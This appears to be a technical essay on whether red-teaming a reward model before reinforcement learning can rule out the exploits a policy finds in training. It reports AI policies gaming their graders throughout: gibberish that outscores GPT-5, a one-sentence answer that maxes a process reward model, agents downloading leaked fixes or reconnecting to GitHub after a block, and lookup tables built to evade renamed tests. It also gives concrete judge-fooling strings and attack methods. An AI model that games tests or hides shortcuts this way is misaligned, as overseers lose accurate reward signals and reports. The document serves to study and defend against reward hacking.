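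The largest totals also come from runs that did not use reward models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Khatri and colleagues' models learned from rule-based checks of mathematical answers and similar tasks. Guo and colleagues write that they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tend to hack them in large-scale training. DeepSeek-R1 also had to learn general helpfulness, so they used rewards based on human preferences, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage, because they had found that more such training could lead to reward hacking. This limit helped protect the reward models by giving the policy less time to search them for exploits.

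Reinforcement learning runs use a lot of computing power, and the amount has grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for their largest run, and they give the same figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained on a different type of chip. They report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

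The ratio between the counts in the table doesn't measure relative strength, because a red team's attempts aren't equivalent to a policy's. One step of a gradient search yields more information than one score. A red team can also devote every attempt to a suspected weakness, while most of a policy's answers are ordinary attempts at the task. In Xiaomi's case, though, a single attempt by the policy uses between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens and can include many actions, each of which might uncover a shortcut. Given these differences, a red team doesn't have to match a run's sample count to meet the standard, but it does need some argument that its smaller number of attempts would cover the exploits the run would find.

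### The four reasons in a training run

Balesni and colleagues gave four reasons why a red team may have an advantage over the AI system it stands in for: iteration, special knowledge, extra tools and help from trusted models. They were writing about a system that might scheme after deployment, and a policy in training differs from such a system on all four points.

Iteration favours the policy during training. A deployed system may get only one chance, but in training a failed attempt is a low-scoring answer. The update makes that answer slightly less likely, and the policy writes the next batch. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these rounds. Even when an exploit is detected, the penalty may be small. Xiaomi checks its coding runs for cheating, and when its grader confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked solution, that attempt gets zero reward, the same as an honest failure. Detection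 would hinder the policy more if developers responded by stopping the run and restoring an earlier version of the policy.

The red team can also iterate, and it can learn more from each failure. A person who sees that the reward model gives a flattering answer a low score can work out why and try a subtler one, whereas a policy update only shifts some probabilities. But a person needs hours or days to rethink an attack, so a project may have time for dozens or hundreds of rounds, while a training run has thousands.

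The red team still starts with more knowledge of the reward model. It can study the model's training data, look for groups of questions that the data barely covers, and test for every published bias. The policy starts without most of this knowledge, although the text it learned from may include discussions of common biases. But each score during training adds information about this particular reward model to the policy's weights. After five million scores, the policy has had far more direct contact with the reward model than most testers will. The red team's lead is therefore more secure for documented weaknesses than for those nobody suspects.

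The red team's most reliable advantage over the policy is its tools. It can use the reward model's gradients, inspect its activations and compare it with other graders, none of which a normal policy update involves. This advantage shrinks when developers train the policy as an agent with its own tools. Xiaomi describes cases in which a policy asked to repair software used a package installer to download a newer release and read the solution from it. A red team that examined only written answers would have had fewer tools than that policy.

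AI models may give the red team a greater advantage in testing a reward model than in a control evaluation, where the testers can't trust the system under test to help them. Before a training run, the red team usually has access to the starting policy and can use it to write candidate answers. But the policy improves during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a red team whose helper matched the policy at the start would have been well behind by the end.

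### Stumbling on an exploit and reasoning towards one

A policy can find an exploit without anything like a plan. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition mathematics, using scores from a process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the problems never exceeded 4%. To find out why the score rose, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to a separate set of problems, keeping the mathematics the same. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so by this measure about 43% of the gain came from style.

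The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and could hardly solve the problems. It didn't need to understand the reward model, because each update only had to favour wrong solutions whose phrasing happened to score slightly higher. The red team's greater intelligence is therefore no reassurance against exploits of this kind, since finding them doesn't depend on the policy's intelligence.

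A policy that writes out its reasoning can also look for shortcuts deliberately. Xiaomi quotes several examples from software repair. When asked to fix an error in Sphinx, a program for producing documentation, the policy wrote that the issue was "likely fixed in later versions" and then listed the available versions. In other examples, it downloaded newer code for pytest and Matplotlib to find the fix there. A policy that reasons this way doesn't have to find the shortcut by chance on each task, since the same idea works on many projects.

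Xiaomi's excerpts show a policy reasoning about where to find a solution. None mentions the tests that determine the reward, so they are not evidence that the policy was reasoning about its grader. Reasoning about a grader could mean, for example, working out which features a reward model scores highly and writing the answer to match. Xiaomi also found that policies trained without an additional quality grader increasingly suppressed errors and changed settings specific to the evaluation. These changes look like attempts to pass the tests, but the finished code can't show whether the policy had thought about the tests or was repeating habits that had earned rewards before.

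Training can turn an exploit found by chance into a reasoned strategy. In Xiaomi's version of GRPO, all the tokens in an attempt, including the policy's reasoning, start from the same advantage. If a line of reasoning leads to an exploit once, the update makes both more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero similarly learned to check and revise its work, although its rewards covered only the correctness and format of its output.

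The two routes call for different strengths in a red team. To catch exploits that a policy stumbles on, testers need to cover a wide range of ordinary answers with a check sensitive enough to detect small undeserved gains. To catch exploits that it reasons its way to, they need to think of strategies at least as good as the policy's, which is much closer to the comparison of ability in a control evaluation. If the starting model reasons its way to an exploit in 1% of its answers, 10,000 samples will contain about 100 examples, and the red team should find it easily. A strategy that the policy learns to devise only during training is much harder to catch, because samples from the starting model may not contain it.

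## Training an attacker against a reward model

A red team can train an attacker model against the reward model to look in advance for some of the strategies that a policy would learn only during training. But an attacker trained only to get high scores might learn to write good answers, because a reasonable reward model scores those highly too. Each method therefore needs a way to distinguish exploits from good answers, and how it does so affects which exploits it finds.

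The table below compares four methods. TOMPA is the gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues. Adv-RM is by Bukharin and colleagues, and Adversarial Reward Auditing is by Beigi and colleagues. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attacks a policy and its reward model together.

| Method | How it separates exploits from good answers | What it uses from the reward model | What the reward model reads |
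|---|---|---|---|
| TOMPA | A fixed rule scrambles every answer | Scores | Gibberish |
| Adv-RM | A second reward model has to score the answer low | Scores | The attacker's text as written |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | A filter picks out suspicious answers afterwards | Scores and activations | Text that a KL penalty keeps close to ordinary language |
| ARES | The attacking model writes a harmful answer on request | Scores | Fluent text |

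### Keeping good answers out of the search

Language models handle text as numbered tokens. TOMPA's attacker writes an ordinary answer, and a fixed mapping changes what each token stands for before the reward model reads it. In one version, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary at random. In the other, they kept the numbers but used an attacker and a reward model that had different vocabularies, so the same number stood for different word fragments. Either way, the reward model receives nonsense, and the attacker learns through GRPO which of its answers turn into nonsense that scores well.

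Zhang and colleagues tested the trained attackers on 100 prompts from a separate collection. On Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48 and random tokens scored below zero. The attack's outputs averaged 43.78 with the shuffled vocabulary, and 100% of them beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With the mismatched vocabularies, they averaged 33.64 and 97.6% beat GPT-5's answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the shuffled vocabulary's 26-point lead implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. The attack also worked on a Qwen-based reward model from the same series, with success rates of 92.9% and 97.9%.

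A red team can easily miss exploits like these if it tests only truncated outputs. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the mismatched version's outputs, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length they tried up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 at the full length of 2,048.

Adv-RM leaves the attacker's text unscrambled and uses a second reward model to identify poor answers. The attacker's reward for an answer is

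$$\begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the score from the target, $r_2$ is the score from the second reward model, and $T$ is the average score that the target gives the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ makes any answer below the threshold worse than any answer above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so the attacker gains far more from a low second score than from a high first one.

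For example, let $\lambda$ be 10 and $T$ be 0. Suppose answer X scores 1.5 with the target and 1.4 with the second reward model, while answer Y scores 0.5 and −2. The attacker's reward is −12.5 for X and 20.5 for Y, so it learns to write Y. An ordinary policy trained only on the target's scores would learn to write X.

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack in a synthetic setting where a large reward model supplied the true reward. The attacker passed their strict test on 93% of the training prompts and on all the test prompts. They then attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators compared 50 pairs of answers for each model, and confirmed the attack's success in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to long answers with gibberish in the middle,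 and the 340-billion one to answers without punctuation.

The attack's success depends heavily on the details of its objective. Without the threshold $T$, the success rate on the strict test fell from 93% to zero, and with equal weights on the two reward models it fell to 16%. A red team with the same computing power, the same starting model and a slightly worse objective could have reported finding no flaws in a badly flawed reward model.

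Even with the right formula, Adv-RM tends to miss biases that the two reward models share. Adversarial Reward Auditing avoids the need for a second reward model by training two models against each other. One, the hacker, writes answers. The other, the auditor, reads the reward model's activations as it processes an answer, and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer is genuinely good. The hacker tries to maximise

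$$r + \lambda_A \ln A - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The middle term penalizes answers that look suspicious. Beigi and colleagues set $\lambda_A$ to 0.5, so an answer the auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, while one rated 1% likely loses 2.3.

The auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, and not every high-scoring answer from the hacker is one. Beigi and colleagues give each answer a suspicion score by multiplying two factors. The first is the hacker's score minus the score of the answer people preferred, divided by the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 0 and the hacker's 5, this factor is 1.5. The second is one minus the similarity between two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to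 the hacker's. In this example, a similarity of 0.2 gives a suspicion score of 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. If the similarity is 1, the suspicion score is zero, however high the hacker's answer scores.

If people in the training comparisons preferred flattering answers, a flattering answer moves the activations in the preferred direction and looks genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that follow this direction or come from faults in the preference data.

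The auditor did well in other respects. On 500 high-scoring genuine answers and 500 high-scoring exploits, the reward model's averages were nearly identical, at 0.91 and 0.89, while the auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21. Exploits also spread between tasks. After training only to cheat in programming tasks, a hacker gave in to users who disagreed with a correct answer 59% of the time, up from 36%.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, exclude good answers more simply, by starting from a model trained on preference data with the labels reversed, which tends to write answers that people would reject. At each step, they choose one of the model's most likely next tokens that the reward model scores highly, with some weight on fluency. The method does not require training the attacker on scores. It found overrated bad answers about as well as simpler methods did,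 and its clearest advantage was in finding good answers that score too low, which are errors but not exploits.

### Attacking the policy and the reward model together

ARES, by Liang and colleagues, doesn't train its attacking model either. The attacker is an eight-billion-parameter language model called the Safety Mentor. It builds a harmful request from four parts (a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic) and writes one harmful answer and one safe answer, which the reward model scores. The policy also answers the request, and an LLM judge rates that answer for harm. When an attack succeeds, ARES raises the weight of each part used by up to 40%, so later requests use those parts more often.

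Testing the reward model and the policy on the same request helps show which flaws matter for training. If the reward model prefers the Safety Mentor's harmful answer but the policy would never write one, the flaw may never affect training. If the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model scores it low, training should correct the policy. The dangerous case is when the policy already writes a harmful answer and the reward model scores it high, because training would then reinforce it.

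Liang and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. Their search generated 4,000 samples and found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5%, which doesn't separate the reward model's failures from the policy's. They retrained the reward model on its failures, then used it to retrain the policy. A second search found vulnerabilities at a rate of 4.3%, and many of these involved ambiguous requests where it is hard to say what a safe answer would be.

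That is a large improvement, but only against attacks that ARES can build. It builds them from a fixed list of parts, and each request is a single message in fluent language. Liang and colleagues say that ARES isn't designed for attacks that use odd strings of tokens, and that the judge's blind spots limit what it can find. ARES also tests only for harmful content, so a reward model could pass and still overrate long or flattering answers.

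### What retraining on the attacks achieves

Attackers like these can also supply training data. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of Adv-RM's successful attacks to the original comparisons, each paired with a better answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, and after two rounds of this process the attack no longer succeeded.

The repaired reward models were also better for training. With real preference data, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

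Beigi and colleagues compared several repairs by using each to train the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the rates of two kinds of misbehaviour in the resulting policies.

| Reward in training | Gives in to users who disagree | Cheats on visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on Adv-RM's attacks | 47.6% | 36.4% |
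| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original score, reduced when the auditor suspects an exploit | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Each repair reduced cheating, but none returned it to its starting rate. Retraining on Adv-RM's attacks removed a little over a third of the increase. This suggests that developers shouldn't assume a reward model has no exploits left when Adv-RM stops finding them. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison didn't test whether a new Adv-RM search would have failed after the repairs.

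Training a reward model on one attacker's outputs may make it more robust to that attacker but not to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how well such training carries over to other attacks in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They edited answers that people had rejected, step by step, to make the reward model score them above the preferred answer. One attack used the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, while another swapped in words that a language model found plausible in context. Training against the gradient-guided swaps cut their success rate from 95% to 68%, but reduced the success rate of the plausible swaps only from 99% to 97%.

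Adv-RM's failure after two rounds of retraining and the 4.3% in ARES's second search are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The repair may have lowered $P(F \mid R)$, the probability in the standard, by removing only the exploits that this attacker was good at finding. Developers would learn more from testing with an attacker that was not used in the repair.

### How often serious searches succeed

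Strong attacks nearly always work on current reward models before any repair. TOMPA and Adv-RM are two examples. In a third, Tamber and colleagues ran three editing attacks on an ordinary reward model with three billion parameters, using 100 prompts for which it had originally ranked the answers correctly. The attacks succeeded 93% to 99% of the time, and one used only crude changes such as swapping characters and repeating words. Tamber and colleagues assume that a rejected answer is still worse than the preferred one after dozens of edits, which is very likely for random typos and a little less certain for plausible word swaps.

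They allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each, or about 131,000 candidates for a single answer. They found that the same reward models could seem misleadingly robust with smaller budgets.

Other types of test also reveal flaws. *HARVE* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs of good and exploitative answers. Eight reward models tested on it failed severely on particular patterns. LLM judges did no better in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where answers consisting only of punctuation misled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time, and the words "Thought process:" misled two large open models 60 to 90% of the time.

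Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for such strings automatically, using each judge's own predictions of what text might come next. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions, replacing whole answers with the strings. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, at least one string from the pool changed the verdict from "wrong" to "right" for more than 90% of the questions. This measure somewhat overstates the attack's strength, since the pools could contain hundreds of strings, and the median rate for a single string was 30%.

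Published results probably overstate how often attacks succeed, because researchers have less reason to write up failed attacks. Still, the failures in these papers often come from weak methods. Bukharin and colleagues also tried two older attacks on the synthetic reward model that Adv-RM defeated. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other rewrote answers in styles such as Biblical prose. Neither ever passed the strict test, although both had many more attempts per prompt than Adv-RM.

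Most current learned reward models will therefore fail this standard, because a red team strong enough for a failed search to be informative will usually find an exploit. Developers who find no exploit in an untreated reward model should first suspect that their search was too weak.

### When a success overstates the danger

A trained attacker can find flaws that the planned training run would never reach.

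One reason is that the attacker and the policy pursue different rewards. In the earlier example, Adv-RM's attacker learned to write answer Y, while a policy would have preferred answer X, which both reward models liked. To measure how much this matters, Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance, so that they had ample opportunity to exploit the reward model. In the synthetic setting, 1% to 3% of the resulting attacks passed the strict test, compared with 93% to 100% for Adv-RM. On the three leading reward models, human annotators confirmed 18% to 24% of the ordinary policies' attacks, compared with 79% to 100% of Adv-RM's. The overtrained policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

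Those policies were trained for a fairly short time, though. The longest run lasted 240 steps, or about 61,000 answers if its batches were the same size as the attacker's. In some of the production runs described earlier, the reward model scored millions of answers, and the policy could have found exploits that these policies missed.

A KL penalty also keeps the policy away from many exploits. Suppose a policy learned to give the same string of $n$ tokens every time. Its divergence from the starting model would then be

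$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = n \ln P$$

where $P$ is the string's perplexity under the starting model, roughly the number of equally likely choices the model has at each token. TOMPA's strings are up to 2,048 tokens long. With a perplexity of only 10, an invented figure that is probably low for gibberish, the divergence would be about 4,700. Even a small multiplier of 0.01 would then subtract 47 points from the reward, more than the 26 points that the gibberish gains over GPT-5's answers. The policy would lose by switching.

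The calculation is rough because repeated fragments are easier to predict and would lower the perplexity. It also assumes that developers apply the penalty to the whole answer, and some runs have no penalty. Even without a penalty, the policy is unlikely to write anything close to the gibberish, because it lacks the mapping that lets TOMPA's attacker produce it from ordinary sentences. The same concern applies to gradient-guided token search, which Li and colleagues say produces strings with perplexities between a million and a hundred million.

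Li and colleagues limited their own search to strings with perplexities between about 1 and 100, which a policy might plausibly write. When a string replaced the whole answer, the judge Qwen3-30B accepted at least one string for every question. When the strings were added to a wrong solution, this judge and the others in the Qwen and Gemma families accepted the result at most 23% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained policies against Qwen3-30B without showing them any of the strings. Training collapsed into false positives in five of ten runs on one mathematics dataset and three of ten on another.

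The attack's 100% success rate therefore overstated the danger, but the danger was still large, since eight of 20 training runs failed. When Li and colleagues repeated the runs with a judge they had retrained on such strings, none collapsed.

Ordinary training can also produce exploits as deceptive as an attacker's. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against LLM judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies learned to write adversarial outputs that also received high scores from the stronger judge used for evaluation and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark. Developers who dismiss an exploit on the grounds that no normal policy would find it therefore need evidence about their own training run.

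An attack that succeeds against almost every reward model also provides little evidence about any one of them. Suppose it succeeds against 95% of the reward models whose training runs would go wrong and 90% of those whose runs would go well. If the chance of a bad run was 50% before the attack, a success raises it only to 51%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. The red team can make its results more useful by recording how hard the attack was and how likely the starting policy would be to write the exploit. It could also build the attacker from the production policy, which would keep the search closer to outputs the training run could reach.

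Tamber and colleagues measured an attack's difficulty by the number of edits it needed, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. After they trained the reward model against several attacks at once, the average for gradient-guided swaps rose from 94 to 272, although the attack still succeeded 65% of the time. They then trained policies against larger reward models, with and without the same adversarial training. The policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models moved less far from their starting point. An LLM judge preferred their answers in about 46% of comparisons and the other policies' answers in 39% to 43%. The advantage is modest, and the judge may have its own weaknesses, but the result suggests that attacks can expose weaknesses that matter in training even when no policy would write the attacking text.

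## Cases where a search found nothing and training found an exploit

To learn how informative a failed search is, researchers have to train a policy against the same grader. Tiwari and colleagues used both search and training on two process reward models. Their search quadrupled the scores given by a small Skywork model but failed on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A small policy trained against the Qwen model then found an exploit within 100 updates.

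### A search that could only add tokens

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and anyone who uses one has to turn those scores into a single score. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the Skywork model, because it estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. They used the lowest step score for the Qwen model, because Alibaba trained it to locate the first error.

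The search started from eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It looked for one string of tokens that would raise the average score when added to each of them:

$$\text{maximise over } a: \quad \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} S(q_k,\, t_k + a) - \lambda H(a)$$

Here $q_k$ is a question, $t_k$ a flawed solution to it and $a$ the string of added tokens. $S$ is the reward model's score for the solution with the tokens added. The tokens came after the solution for the Skywork models, but between the question and the solution for the Qwen model, because tokens placed after the first error would not have affected its score.

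The last term is there because gradients deal in small changes, and one token can't turn slightly into another. Tiwari and colleagues therefore let each position hold a blend of tokens, with weight $w_{j,v}$ on token $v$ at position $j$, and penalised the entropy of the blend:

$$H(a) = -\sum_{j}\sum_{v} w_{j,v}\ln w_{j,v}$$

The entropy at a position is zero when one token has all the weight and about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. The multiplier $\lambda$ rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations. By the end, splitting each of 100 positions between two tokens would have brought a penalty of 6.9 points. Scores go no higher than 1, so the search could not have made up for that penalty and had to settle on real tokens.

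Tiwari and colleagues then added the finished strings to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used.

| Reward model | 2024 solutions, unchanged | With 1 token | With 50 tokens | With 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, unchanged | With 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
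| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The smaller Skywork model gave flawed solutions nearly full marks when they ended in the right 100-token string, typically made up of connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting. The larger Skywork model's scores rose only a little. Every string lowered the Qwen model's average score on the 2024 solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues concluded that it "resists optimization entirely". Skywork and Qwen scores measure different things, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but a developer choosing a reward model on this evidence would have picked Qwen.

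### One sentence and no solution

Tiwari and colleagues next used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, once with scores from the smaller Skywork model and once with scores from the Qwen model. The Skywork run produced the elaborate, wrong solutions described earlier. In the Qwen run, the average score reached 1.0, the maximum, within the first 100 updates, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to respond to every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

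This works because a solution's score is the lowest score among its steps. If four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.60, and the third contains the error, the solution scores 0.10. Added tokens can improve that score only by raising the score of the wrong step, and the gain is limited by whichever step then scores lowest. An answer that consists only of a harmless opening sentence has one step and no error, so its score is the score of that sentence.

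The search could never have tried this answer, because it could only add tokens to solutions that already contained mistakes. The policy wrote its answers from scratch and could leave the mathematics out. Running the search for a million iterations instead of a thousand would still have left every flawed solution in place. A person without gradients could have typed the exploit sentence and checked its score in seconds. An attacker that writes whole answers, such as the one Zhang and colleagues trained, would not have had this restriction either.

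The placement of the tokens probably also contributed to the contrast between the two reward models. The Skywork score comes from the end of the text, where the search put its tokens, so the attack acted directly on the score. In the Qwen model, the tokens had to influence every later step from a distance. Some of the Qwen model's apparent robustness therefore probably came from a mismatch between the attack and the scoring rule.

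A simpler test in the same study came closer to finding the exploit. Tiwari and colleagues altered the input and measured how much the scores changed. Changing the numbers in a question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.85 on average, while deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07. The model penalised contradictions heavily but hardly penalised a solution for answering no question. A tester who noticed this might have tried an answer that makes no claims and so can't contradict anything.

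Testers could also have found the exploit in the literature. In *Stop Summation* (2025), which appeared eleven months before the study by Tiwari and colleagues, policies trained only on a process reward model learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. *Stop Summation* explains that such a reward model scores each step using only the question and the steps before it. An opening remark is a reasonable first step if a solution follows, and the model can't lower the score if none does.

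This makes the failure more troubling for the conservative-adversary standard. Knowing about published weaknesses is one of the red team's more reliable advantages over a policy, but it helps only if the red team's method can test for them. For example, a search that adds tokens cannot test for missing content, even if the people running it know about that weakness.

### How far the result goes

The experiment is small, with eight solutions per search and a single random seed in the listed settings. The scores also depended heavily on the choice of solutions. The Qwen model gave the unaltered flawed solutions an average of 0.658 in the 2024 set and 0.287 in the 2025 set, a gap larger than the 0.22-point drop after the search added 100 tokens. A model built to find errors should have scored the flawed 2024 solutions much lower than 0.658 even before any attack.

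The search may have been weak even within its own limits. It was meant to maximise the score but ended below its starting point. Adding a single token cut the average from 0.658 to 0.355, and adding 100 recovered only part of the loss. A better optimiser might have found a string that raised the score of every step. The study therefore shows only that this search found no string that worked, not that the Qwen model withstands added tokens.

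Two reward models are also too few to estimate a success rate. By the standard set out earlier, the search succeeded on the smaller Skywork model and failed on the Qwen model. On the Skywork model, it found flawed answers that scored at least as high as the policy's. One success in two is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 99%. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy against the larger Skywork model, so it is unknown whether that model's modest resistance to the search would have carried over to training.

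Evidence in *Stop Summation* suggests that a policy's collapse is not simply due to its being too weak to earn a high score honestly. A policy with seven billion parameters improved from an average of 39.5% to 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks before the exploit took over. In the training curves for that series of models, the collapse came at update 270, after about 138,000 answers. A small KL penalty (multiplier 0.001) did not prevent it, and every run that relied on the process reward model alone also collapsed.

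Supplying the correct final answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept the policy from collapsing in the main experiments. But when the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards in a similar run, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly, and training broke down within five updates.

The exploit is thus well established across several policies and at least two reward models, though only one small experiment pairs it with a failed gradient search. That experiment is enough to refute the general claim that a reward model is safe to train against if a white-box search fails, but not to estimate how often the claim would mislead a developer.

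### Screening thousands of coding tasks

Developers who train coding agents have run much larger searches on a different kind of grader, usually a test suite. The agent works in an environment, a self-contained copy of a software project where it can run commands. In many exploits, the agent finds a finished solution in the environment or online.

Before training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi used an AI agent to look for such exploits. This "hack agent" started from examples of cheating in earlier experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files, and then looked for new ways to cheat. It found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that Xiaomi's clean-up procedures did not cover. Engineers fixed these and reran the agent, which repeatedly found more, until it could not find a working exploit in any environment.

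This is a serious search by the standards of published work, and it exposed exploits that earlier policies had not used. But the process repeats until the search fails, so the final failure could mean either that no exploits remain or that the hack agent can't find them. The policy may also have become more capable than the hack agent, since the larger MiMo-V2.6 model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training.

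Xiaomi kept auditing the policy's attempts throughout the run despite the clean screening result, noting that the policy "may discover shortcuts that were not found during adversarial screening". Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of the attempts. If that share covers all 25,088 attempts in an update, there could still have been up to about 500 confirmed hacks per update. The figure excludes any hacks the auditors didn't confirm, and confirmed hacks earned no reward, so they had little chance to spread. It also reflects screening and auditing together, so it can't show what the screening achieved alone.

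It is unclear whether the policy found anything new. Xiaomi's examples of cheating, such as installing a newer release of the program under repair, illustrate known patterns, and Xiaomi doesn't identify any of them as an exploit that the hack agent had missed. But the grader confirms a hack only with evidence that the attempt depended on an outside or leaked answer. Any confirmed hack in the final run therefore points to a leak that survived the screening, even if the method of using it was old. The MiMo case shows only that Xiaomi kept looking for exploits after a clean search. Xiaomi has not published an example that would show whether it was right to do so.

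*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used coding tasks that Xiaomi had released. In 519 of 2,698 tasks (19%), it found the finished implementation still on the main branch of the project's version history, where an agent could have copied it. If the hack agent had cleared those tasks, it missed a simple exploit on a large scale. But neither company has said that the hack agent cleared them, and the released tasks may differ from the ones Xiaomi screened, so this isn't a confirmed failure of the search.

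### What 305 fixes represent

General Reasoning, where Zarov and colleagues work, trained a 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work in groups of up to nine agents. The company audited the model's 147 training environments before the run, and merged a further 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training.

In the later audits, the team examined between 10,000 and 100,000 working sessions every one to three days. It searched the records for signs of cheating, such as commands that accessed later versions of a project, and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. It also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what they actually did.

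In one task, the agents had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A submission that printed "error" for every input earned 28.74 points, three quarters of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In another environment, the agents had to write a database server in the programming language Rust. One group submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python.

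The total of 305 is not a count of exploits, because many of the fixes made the training more reliable without closing one. Zarov and colleagues sorted the problems into overlapping categories and counted the environments that needed each kind of fix. Leaked reference answers affected 60 environments, constant answers that scored too well affected 16, and solutions that agents could recover from files or version history affected 14. But 49 environments had faults that ended sessions early, and 34 had broken tasks or wrong grades.

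The earlier audits also differ from a failed search by a capable red team. Zarov and colleagues describe them as checks of quality and reliability, and compare what the agents found with what people found by reviewing code. Their conclusion that "the policy is the most thorough auditor" is therefore well supported when the alternative is code review, but the comparison doesn't show whether the policy would be more thorough than a red team that spent weeks trying to cheat.

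### When closing one exploit leads to another

The Avalon-M1 records are more informative about what happens after a repair. In OpenSWE, a collection of software-repair tasks, agents could read the official fix in the project's version history. The team removed that part of the history, but a later audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the project or the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points and the others 0.05, so they accounted for roughly 87% of all points.

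Under the GRPO arithmetic described earlier, repairing one exploit can make another spread faster. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, eight pass by reading the version history, one passes by downloading the fix and seven fail. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.88. If developers block access to the history and those eight attempts now fail, the download is the only success and its advantage rises to 3.9. The policy is no better at downloading the fix, but each update now reinforces the download more than four times as strongly. Avalon-M1 used different training algorithms, so these numbers illustrate the effect rather than reconstruct the run.

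Alibaba saw the same shift while training a coding model. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), its engineers had followed standard practice and removed the links and labels through which agents were known to reach later versions of a project. Later in training, the agents began reconnecting projects to GitHub or downloading the history with other tools. The engineers then blocked any command that combined a project's web address with a download tool, and found almost no cheating when they read through the agents' subsequent attempts. The initial protections addressed a known leak and involved no adversarial search, so this case too shows the limits of a precaution rather than of a red team.

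In the most elaborate example from the Avalon-M1 run, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agents could see the test programs, and the environment contained an existing compiler. To stop agents from storing the expected outputs in a table, the graders changed the names and spacing in the test programs before the final check. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the submission scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. The graders then made further changes, such as adding redundant brackets, and the table failed on 98.6% of the programs.

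A red team that had tested the original defence with a plain table of answers would have correctly reported that the attack failed. But the policy found a version of the attack that the defence did not cover. Zarov and colleagues recommend removing the condition that makes a whole family of exploits possible, in this case by generating fresh test programs for every check, instead of blocking each version as it appears.

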